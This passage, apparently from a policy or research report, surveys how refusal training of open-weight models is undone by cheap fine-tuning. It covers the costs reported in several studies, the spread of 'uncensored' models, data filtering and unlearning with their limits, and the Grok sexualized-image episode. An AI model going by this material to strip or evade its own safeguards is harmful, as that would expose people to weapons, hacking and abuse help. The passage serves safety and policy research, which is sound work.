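where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. At a probability of 1% this quantity is 4.6, and at 90% it is 0.1. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Both methods change which answer the model tends to give. They are not designed to delete what it learned in pretraining.

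Refusal training seemed likely to work better than an output filter, for good reasons. The refusals work in any program that runs the model, with no separate installation. A model can also respond to the meaning of a request, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter compared each picture with 17 fixed concepts. And undoing the training takes more training, which sounded expensive for a large language model.

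Safety training can be undone because the same method works with any answers. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model on answers that comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Meta invested heavily in Llama 2's safety training and described it at length, but its paper did not discuss people retraining the model to undo it.

Developers can add separate safety classifiers that check requests and answers, and OpenAI has published some that anyone can download. These are useful to a company building a chatbot for schoolchildren, but someone running a model on a home computer can leave them out as easily as the first image filter. "Open Technical Problems" calls disabling them "trivial". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers of open models cannot rely on safeguards outside the weights.

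### Two tests of Llama 2

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion weights) and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a service, so the researchers did not need access to its weights.

To test the results, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies forbade. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5. This is stricter than counting refusals, since an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless.

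The table shows the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions in each test.

| Training data | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion weights | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
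| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

OpenAI's fee for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples was under $0.20.

The harmless datasets did less damage, but people who use them have no reason to expect any. Similarly, fine-tuning an image generator on innocent pictures can bring back erased concepts. Qi and colleagues suggest that a language model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

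A company that sells fine-tuning, such as OpenAI, could partly protect its models by adding examples of safe behaviour to every customer's data. When the researchers mixed 100 such examples into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate reached 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Someone who fine-tunes their own copy of Llama 2 can leave the safe examples out.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2-Chat model, the most capable open language model at its release. They used a LoRA adapter, the same kind of add-on that hobbyists make for image generators, and spent less than $200 on one rented GPU and the training data.

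Before fine-tuning, the model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%. Afterwards it refused five. The researchers also asked 103 questions about copyright, a subject missing from their training data, and fine-tuning removed most of the refusals there too. Across both sets, the fine-tuned model refused 1.9% of requests.

The model did not become less capable in the process. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of everyday reasoning. Two tests cannot rule out damage elsewhere, but an attacker could evidently do this without making the model much worse. Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights, the training data and the exact method.

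Refusal training still gave some protection against people who can only write prompts. When the researchers tried a simple prompt trick without changing the weights, the Llama 2 chat models refused 35% to 55% of requests.

The cost of removing refusals kept falling. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing them from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 for under $2.50. The changes fit in an adapter of less than 100 megabytes, which others can download once one person has made it.

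### The supply of "uncensored" models

People who publish such models usually call them "uncensored". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 as of September 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on home computers.

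These totals cannot be read as a trend because the studies used different search terms and counted copies differently. Sokhansanj's search included the word "roleplay", which may have brought in models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. 10a Labs sorted its results with a language model, and no person checked the model's accuracy.

The label is mostly accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones. The failures to comply included nonsense and technical errors as well as refusals.

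Civitai hosted about 33,000 likeness adapters by the earlier estimate, roughly three times the number of uncensored language models. Each adapter depicts one person, so every new target requires another, and deleting half of a site's adapters makes some people harder to depict. Deleting half of its uncensored language models doesn't stop users from getting answers, because they need only one model for questions on any subject and can download one of those that remain.

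People keep making more partly because developers keep releasing new base models. Automation also helped. After a free program that simplifies the process came out in late 2025, new originals rose from about 89 to about 338 a month, according to 10a Labs.

As with image adapters, most makers seem to be individuals or small teams. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published originals, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate.

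People remove refusals for different reasons. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the developer of one removal program objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. Others quoted there mention cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. There is also commercial demand. One company that sells access to AI models paid a well-known maker for an uncensored model of its own.

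It is harder to find out what people do with the altered models. Download counts are a poor guide, as they were for image adapters. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all the altered models, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered model. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million.

10a Labs looked instead at software built on these models and found 1,643 public projects. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. Sexual role-play and stories accounted for under 6%, a much smaller share than among the image models on Civitai. The automated classifier labeled 25% of the projects explicitly malicious, for example because they were designed for fraud or malware. The count may include projects that nobody uses, and it excludes people who run models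 privately.

Evidence of actual harm from these language models is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a refusal-removal program to someone planning scam calls. By contrast, analysts have found thousands of abusive pictures and videos made with image generators. This difference doesn't show that language models do less harm, because a sexual deepfake is itself evidence that someone used a generator, while it's rarely possible to tell from a scam or an attack which model helped, if any did.

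Some people also don't need an altered model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot test of 27 models, most of them open, on requests related to terrorism. Two models without refusals complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and compliance rose from 17% when the person asking stated a harmful purpose to 42% when they claimed to be a researcher.

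### What the model already knows

Removing a refusal does not teach a language model anything. It exposes what the model learned in pretraining, including its mistakes. Let c be the share of harmful requests that a model agrees to answer, and k the share of those answers that are good enough to help. The share of requests that produce real help is then

c × k

Suppose fine-tuning raises c from 5% to 99%, about as much as in Lermen's experiment. If k is 2% because the model knows little about the subject, the product ck rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If k is 60%, it rises from 3% to about 59%. The same cheap fine-tuning therefore becomes more dangerous as developers release more knowledgeable models.

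A likeness adapter changes k instead. Stable Diffusion was not trained on pictures of a particular classmate, so it cannot reproduce her likeness even with its filter switched off. The adapter adds her face to what the model can draw, and twenty photographs of her contain nearly all the missing information.

Fine-tuning can also add knowledge to a language model, but the person doing it must already have that knowledge in some form. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with an image generator can easily get photographs of her to train it on, but someone who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon usually doesn't know how. If they had good instructions to train the model on, they could simply read them. A skilled group might still train a model on specialist material and give it to people with less skill.

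Because of this difference, developers can remove a language model's refusals before release and measure what information it can give about weapons or hacking. Developers of image generators have no equivalent test, because they cannot check a model in advance against every face that users might add.

### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, its two open language models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, far more than the $200 that Lermen's group spent. They retrained the larger model with OpenAI's own methods.

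They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals of them close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

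In biology, the fine-tuned model improved greatly, partly because it had stopped refusing. The original model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall it fell short of o3, although the two were about level on outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio.

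Hacking scores barely changed. The original model had never refused those tasks, so compliance training had no hidden ability to expose. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, and extra training on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI wanted to release the model and judged the results itself, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that better supporting software might have raised the scores, and that they did not try putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

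Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard on an open model. In 2026, the company ran a test similar to OpenAI's on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Its summary of the result includes no scores, so the result is harder to assess than OpenAI's.

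These tests go further than those Black Forest Labs and the ten video developers reported, none of which covered a retrained model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says developers should treat such testing as necessary before any open release.

Practices also vary among language-model developers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that the unmodified model's safeguards did not block offensive hacking tasks. An attacker therefore did not need to remove refusals for those tasks.

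OpenAI and Thinking Machines both gave weight to how much their models added to the risk from open models already available for download. A developer can pass that test with a model slightly more capable than existing ones, and the next developer can then use that model as the new baseline. Ten successive releases that each raise scores on a dangerous task by three points would raise them by 30 in total, even though no single release looks like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the total risk too.

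## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of language-model training data

Fine-tuning can remove a language model's refusals, but the model can then provide only information it has learned. A developer could therefore try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training text. But filtering did little to protect open image generators from retraining, since 200 pictures were enough to teach one of them a concept missing from its training data.

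Filtering has worked better on text in some tests, mainly for factual knowledge about biology. It did much less against hacking, where a model can do a lot with general programming skill.

### Removing documents on biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some with documents related to biological weapons and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about as many as the smallest Llama 2.

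The researchers used 24,453 scientific papers on subjects that overlap with weapons research, such as virology, as a relatively harmless stand-in for weapons instructions. The papers come from WMDP, a public benchmark that also supplied the questions for testing the models.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model read 15,231 of the papers and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched the training data for these terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. This search needed no GPU and left about 92% of the documents unflagged.

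That left about 35 million flagged documents in the main training data. The "strong" filter removed all of them, along with every flagged document in the final stage of training, which used more scientific text. The "weak" filter differed only in that final stage, where a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them.

On a set of labelled documents, the term search found 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. In Creţu's experiment, the best filter for pictures of children found 94% of them. Even the most compute-intensive version of the text filter added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model.

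### What the filtered models knew

Each WMDP biology question offers four answers, so guessing gives 25%. Many questions also have clues in their answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

They also ran a version with the choices hidden. The program calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, then counted the most probable one as the model's choice. This prevents the model from comparing the answers.

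| Model | Threat questions, choices shown | Threat questions, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the choices were shown, perhaps because some clues remained. Average scores for general ability barely fell, although they can miss damage to related subjects.

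Even the unfiltered model had learned little about the subject. Llama 3.1, an open model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the questions with choices shown. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same filter would keep this knowledge out of a much more capable model.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps. That was two passes through the collection, or 305 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes).

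The researchers compared filtering with unlearning, the language-model counterpart of concept erasure, in which a developer changes a finished model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a subject. Their unlearning method, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject and is meant to preserve that activity for all other text.

Before any retraining, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, but filtering was more resistant to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models substantially resisted it for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking did better in only one of the tampering tests, which altered the network's internal activity while it answered questions with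 the answer choices shown.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. Fine-tuning on safe photographs, however, made Friedrich's filtered image generator produce more unsafe pictures. Ordinary photographs of people may teach a model something useful for drawing nudity, while most encyclopedia articles contain no virology.

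O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps of fine-tuning a large obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-center GPUs, and someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They note that other attacks might work better than theirs.

### Putting the information in the prompt

Filtering training data keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer.

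An assistant that can search the web could find such a passage itself. Image-editing models have a similar weakness, since a user can supply a photograph of a person.

Circuit breaking made it harder for the model to use the abstract, so it complements data filtering. But no combination of the two withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This limits the danger, though less for a novice who needs the paper explained. A company with a closed model could even use this weakness to its advantage, by giving trusted scientists access to a database of sensitive papers while everyone else uses the model without it.

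### Later tests on medicine and proteins

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) applied the same idea to medicine, trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. One filter removed whole documents, and another removed individual tokens within documents.

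A language model can learn from small fragments of text in its training data. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents either leaves such fragments in or removes a lot of harmless text with them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest models, the unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computing used for a document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth of that used for a token-filtered model. Both filters had more effect on larger models. Creţu's group expected filtering to be less effective on larger image generators, but did not train any to check.

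The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

In this experiment, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Some researchers had worried that filtering would make refusal harder, because a model might need to know about a dangerous subject to recognize requests about it. The developers of Safe Latent Diffusion had made a similar argument against removing all inappropriate pictures from training data.

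The results for document filtering in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) are much less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training text and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. A filtered model with about one billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Adding an unlearning method called RMU after training raised this to 150,000 tokens.

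O'Brien's models had withstood retraining on about 3,000 times as much text. The most likely explanation is that the two groups measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer O'Brien's questions. Glarou and Jaggi also compared their filtered model with one trained on about 21 billion tokens, rather than O'Brien's 550 billion, so the filtered model had less to learn to match it. No experiment has separated these explanations, and a claim that a filter survives a given amount of retraining means little without a definition of what counts as recovering the filtered knowledge.

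Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger defence. In addition to filtering, every 50 training steps they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, the defence only tripled the number. It did little harm to general text prediction but somewhat worsened performance on biology. The researchers acknowledge that 2.09 million tokens is still a small amount.

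Filtering failed more clearly in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that an attacker could undo the filtering with relatively few resources, and concluded that developers need other safeguards, such as controls on access to the models or the data.

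Filtering also did little to make models refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion weights whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart and was easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, because these don't depend on specialist knowledge.

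### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

Hacking requires some specialist facts, but also skill in reading and writing code. Moonshot measured how removing hacking material affected Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. It launched the model in its own apps on October 23, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by November 4.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both from the open model's training but kept the general coding tasks.

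To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and asked it to write working attacks, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

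The cuts therefore prevented only part of the improvement over Kimi K3:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17

About five-sixths of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the security data. This suggests that most of the improvement came from getting better at programming and at finishing long tasks, though some may have come from security material that the filter missed.

Outside tests of Kimi K3 suggest that general ability is important for hacking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the model's gap with the best closed models more to lower reliability over long operations than to weaker basic knowledge of cybersecurity. NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Training a model to be more persistent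 and recover from its mistakes will probably also make it better at hacking.

The 9.5-point drop may understate the effect of the cuts. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and the uncut version scored so close to perfect that harder tasks might have shown a clearer difference between the two.

Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. "Deep Ignorance", by contrast, tested filtering from the start of training. Maier's summary of the K3.1 Pro announcement mentions no attempt to restore the removed skill by fine-tuning.

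Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. By Moonshot's own count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, slightly more than K3.1 Pro.

### Why text might differ from images

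Teaching a model a visual concept may take fewer examples than teaching it a technical subject. In experiments, a few hundred pictures taught Stable Diffusion a new Pokémon, while O'Brien's filtered models resisted retraining on more than 24,000 papers. But these tasks differ greatly in size, since a Pokémon is a single character and virology consists of thousands of facts. A language model might also learn a single fact from very little text, and an image generator might need a great many pictures to learn thousands of unfamiliar characters. No study has compared the two kinds of model on tasks of equal size.

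Another possible reason is that replacement pictures are much easier to find than good technical texts. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding suitable text may become an attacker's main obstacle. They note that WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. This is a conjecture, because nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such text affects an attack's success.

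Scarcity also can't explain the main result of "Deep Ignorance", because the attackers in that experiment already had the papers. If scarcity matters, its effect would add to the resistance measured there. The protein study is consistent with scarcity mattering, since all its data came from public sources and the filtering was easy to reverse, but it doesn't prove that the filtering was easy to reverse because the data was available.

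The role of composition has better support, at least for images. Several experiments have shown that image generators can combine things they learned separately, such as children and glasses. For text, the evidence is indirect. O'Brien's filtered models were trained on plenty of ordinary biology, but they apparently could not infer the missing facts from it, because they did no better than guessing on the threat questions when the answer choices were hidden. This makes sense for a question about which mutations appeared in a particular virus, since the answer depends on laboratory observations.

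Software attacks are different, because a good programmer can often work one out from the code. In this respect, hacking is more like image generation than virology, even though a language model does it. Whether a model can derive what the developer removed may therefore matter more than whether it produces text or pictures.

People can see at once whether a picture shows what they wanted, but a novice can't tell a correct laboratory protocol from a wrong one. If a model succeeds on 23% of attempts, 12 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. Someone generating pictures can pick out a good one, but a novice who has to choose at random among 12 protocols still has only a 23% chance of choosing a correct one.

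This explanation is also a conjecture, since none of these studies had people use a model's answers in a laboratory. If it is right, a filter that only makes a model less accurate would still protect against biological misuse but do little against sexual images. It would also do little against hacking, because an attacker can run the model's program and, if it fails, ask the model to try again.

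## What lawmakers and both sides of the open-model debate took from the image record

On September 22, 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's public release, a member of the US Congress asked the White House to act against it. Since then, both supporters and opponents of limits on open models have cited what happened with image generators. Lawmakers have mostly targeted sexual images and the sites and tools behind them, rather than open release itself.

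### Eshoo's letter

Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and to Alondra Nelson, who then led the White House science office. In the letter, archived by Vote Smart, she urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, to address "this and similar unsafe releases." She also asked for a briefing on what further powers they might need.

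Eshoo reported that people had posted in chat rooms generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women, and that 4chan users were sharing pornography made with the model, some of it depicting real people. She quoted a message in which Emad Mostaque told users who wanted offensive pictures to make them on their own GPUs once the model was released. She noted that users could easily get around the filter because the code was public.

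Parts of Eshoo's letter went further than the evidence. She thought it "plausible and probable" that people had already made pornographic images of real minors, but conceded that nobody could know the extent of the misuse. Nine months later, researchers at Stanford and Thorn documented people using open models to produce CSAM, so her suspicion was reasonable. She also accused Stability AI of taking no discernible steps against misuse, although her letter mentions the filter and the licence.

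Export controls would have been an awkward remedy. The weights had been public for a month, and people abroad already had copies. Stability AI was based in London and the CompVis group in Munich, so it is unclear how far American export rules would have applied. Such rules also restrict transfers to foreigners, so they would not have stopped Americans from making the pictures Eshoo described.

The think tank FAI replied on October 10 with *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), which treated Eshoo's first letter as a call to restrict access to open generators in general. Eight days later, and within four weeks of that letter, she wrote to the same two offices about AI and biosecurity. According to DataGuidance, she referred back to Stable Diffusion to argue that models released without appropriate safeguards can cause real harm.

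### The removed filter as a precedent

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) developed that argument much further in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They expected some future models to be able to help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argued that developers should not release such models openly, at least at first.

Seger and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's filter as their example of a safeguard that people disabled after release. They also said that people can fine-tune an open model, without anyone inspecting the training data, to restore abilities the developer has trained out or to create new ones. But they thought adding a dangerous ability would be harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data, computing power and skill.

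They also warned that publishing one model's weights can expose weaknesses in closed models that other companies keep on their own servers. Researchers had used the weights of open language models to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Finally, they stressed that an open release cannot be undone. Publishing a corrected version does not help much, because people who want to exploit a flaw will keep the old one, as offenders did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

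The image record is good evidence that safeguards on open models fail, but much weaker evidence about how much harm follows, because that depends on what the model can do. Seger and colleagues worried about extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable of it. Their conclusion was about later, more capable models, so it would not have prevented the release of Stable Diffusion.

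Proposed alternatives to open release include gradual release and special access for researchers. How well these work depends on whether anyone outside the company receives the weights. Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked during its researchers-only stage, and Seger and colleagues mention that the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. Giving researchers access through the developer's own servers avoids this problem but limits what they can do with the model.

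They doubted that developers would adopt such measures voluntarily, so they wanted governments to enforce them through liability, licensing or fines. They also recommended that, before releasing a model, developers assess how others might fine-tune it. OpenAI later did this with gpt-oss, but most developers of open image and video generators have published no such assessment.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues thought that much of this debate skipped a step. An open model may be capable of harm, but people may be able to do the same harm without it. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which one can write as

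marginal risk = harm with the open model − harm without it

The second term includes everything people could do with search engines, older software and closed models. If an open language model only repeats facts about a virus that are on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the facts are alarming.

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences work. Only then can the analyst look for evidence that open models increase the harm. The analysis should also state its assumptions and consider whether society could adapt, for example with better detection software.

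Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, the Stanford and Thorn report on CSAM. They noted that a threat may be real even if the analysis of it is incomplete, but such a study cannot show on its own that open models increased the danger.

They then analyzed NCII themselves and found that open image generators posed "considerable marginal risk", even though people had been making sexual fakes with Photoshop for years and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older AI methods to produce more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Someone could fine-tune an open generator to depict a particular person and share the resulting model, which people with no skill could then use. Closed services could at least try to block requests for such images. Unlike most of the other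 threats, NCII also involved real incidents with identifiable victims.

Some of the people who wrote this assessment worked at Hugging Face, Meta and other organizations that publish or host open models. They had reason to play down the risk, which makes their finding on NCII more convincing. Alondra Nelson, one of the two officials Eshoo had written to, was also a co-author.

Kapoor and colleagues did not recommend restricting base models in response to the finding, because they considered it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image generators, many of which could already run on a phone or laptop. They did think it was feasible and justified to crack down on the distribution of models made specifically for NCII, as Civitai did to some extent when it banned models of real people a year later.

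Both groups accepted that users can remove safeguards from open image generators and that this had hurt people, but they disagreed about what it implies for other models. Seger and colleagues concluded that safeguards would fail in the same way on a more dangerous model. Kapoor and colleagues wanted separate evidence for each threat. When they applied their framework to software that finds security flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too.

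Kapoor and colleagues made that judgement in February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way. By late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks for 81% of the flaws in its developer's test. The researchers had expected the answer to change as models improved, so this does not refute their framework, but it does expose a practical difficulty. Evidence of marginal risk tends to arrive after people have used a model to do harm, and by then the developer cannot take the weights back.

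They also acknowledged that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only threats already identified.

### US policy on open weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a government report on open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. In the chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, or simply promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) limits this advice to systems then available, which left a later government free to decide differently about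 stronger models.

The Trump administration has gone further toward openness. After an executive order in June 2026, the White House drew up a voluntary process for vetting the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. In August, three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models made by American companies and adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Because the process is about hacking, it would not have tested image generators for NCII even if it had included open models.

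Congress has been moving in a similar direction. In September, The Star reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

In July, 32 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed a statement against premature restrictions on open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates its own dangers. On December 2, Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported a similar appeal from the Business Software Alliance.

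The point about defenders makes sense for hacking, where the same model can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or for a programmer to fix. It barely applies to NCII, because someone whose classmate has made a sexual deepfake of her gains no protection from having an image generator too.

The government eventually used export controls on AI models, as Eshoo had asked, but against a closed developer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until July 1. It could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled, whereas no company could have switched off Stable Diffusion.

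### A closed generator without effective safeguards

Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed models are inherently safer. The clearest support for that warning so far came from Grok, the AI system built into Elon Musk's social network X.

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported that on December 29, 2025, X offered users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Users could have Grok remove someone's clothes, dress them in a bikini or put them in a sexual pose. They did not need an adapter, a powerful computer or any technical skill.

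The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok then posted at least 1.8 million sexualized pictures of women, or at least 41% of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, put the number of sexualized pictures at about 3 million. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled pictures, or 65%, as sexualized.

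The estimates are closer than they appear because they differ in scope. CCDH counted images of men and children as well as women and covered 11 days, while the newspaper's figure covered nine days. CCDH's total for photorealistic images of women alone was just under two million.

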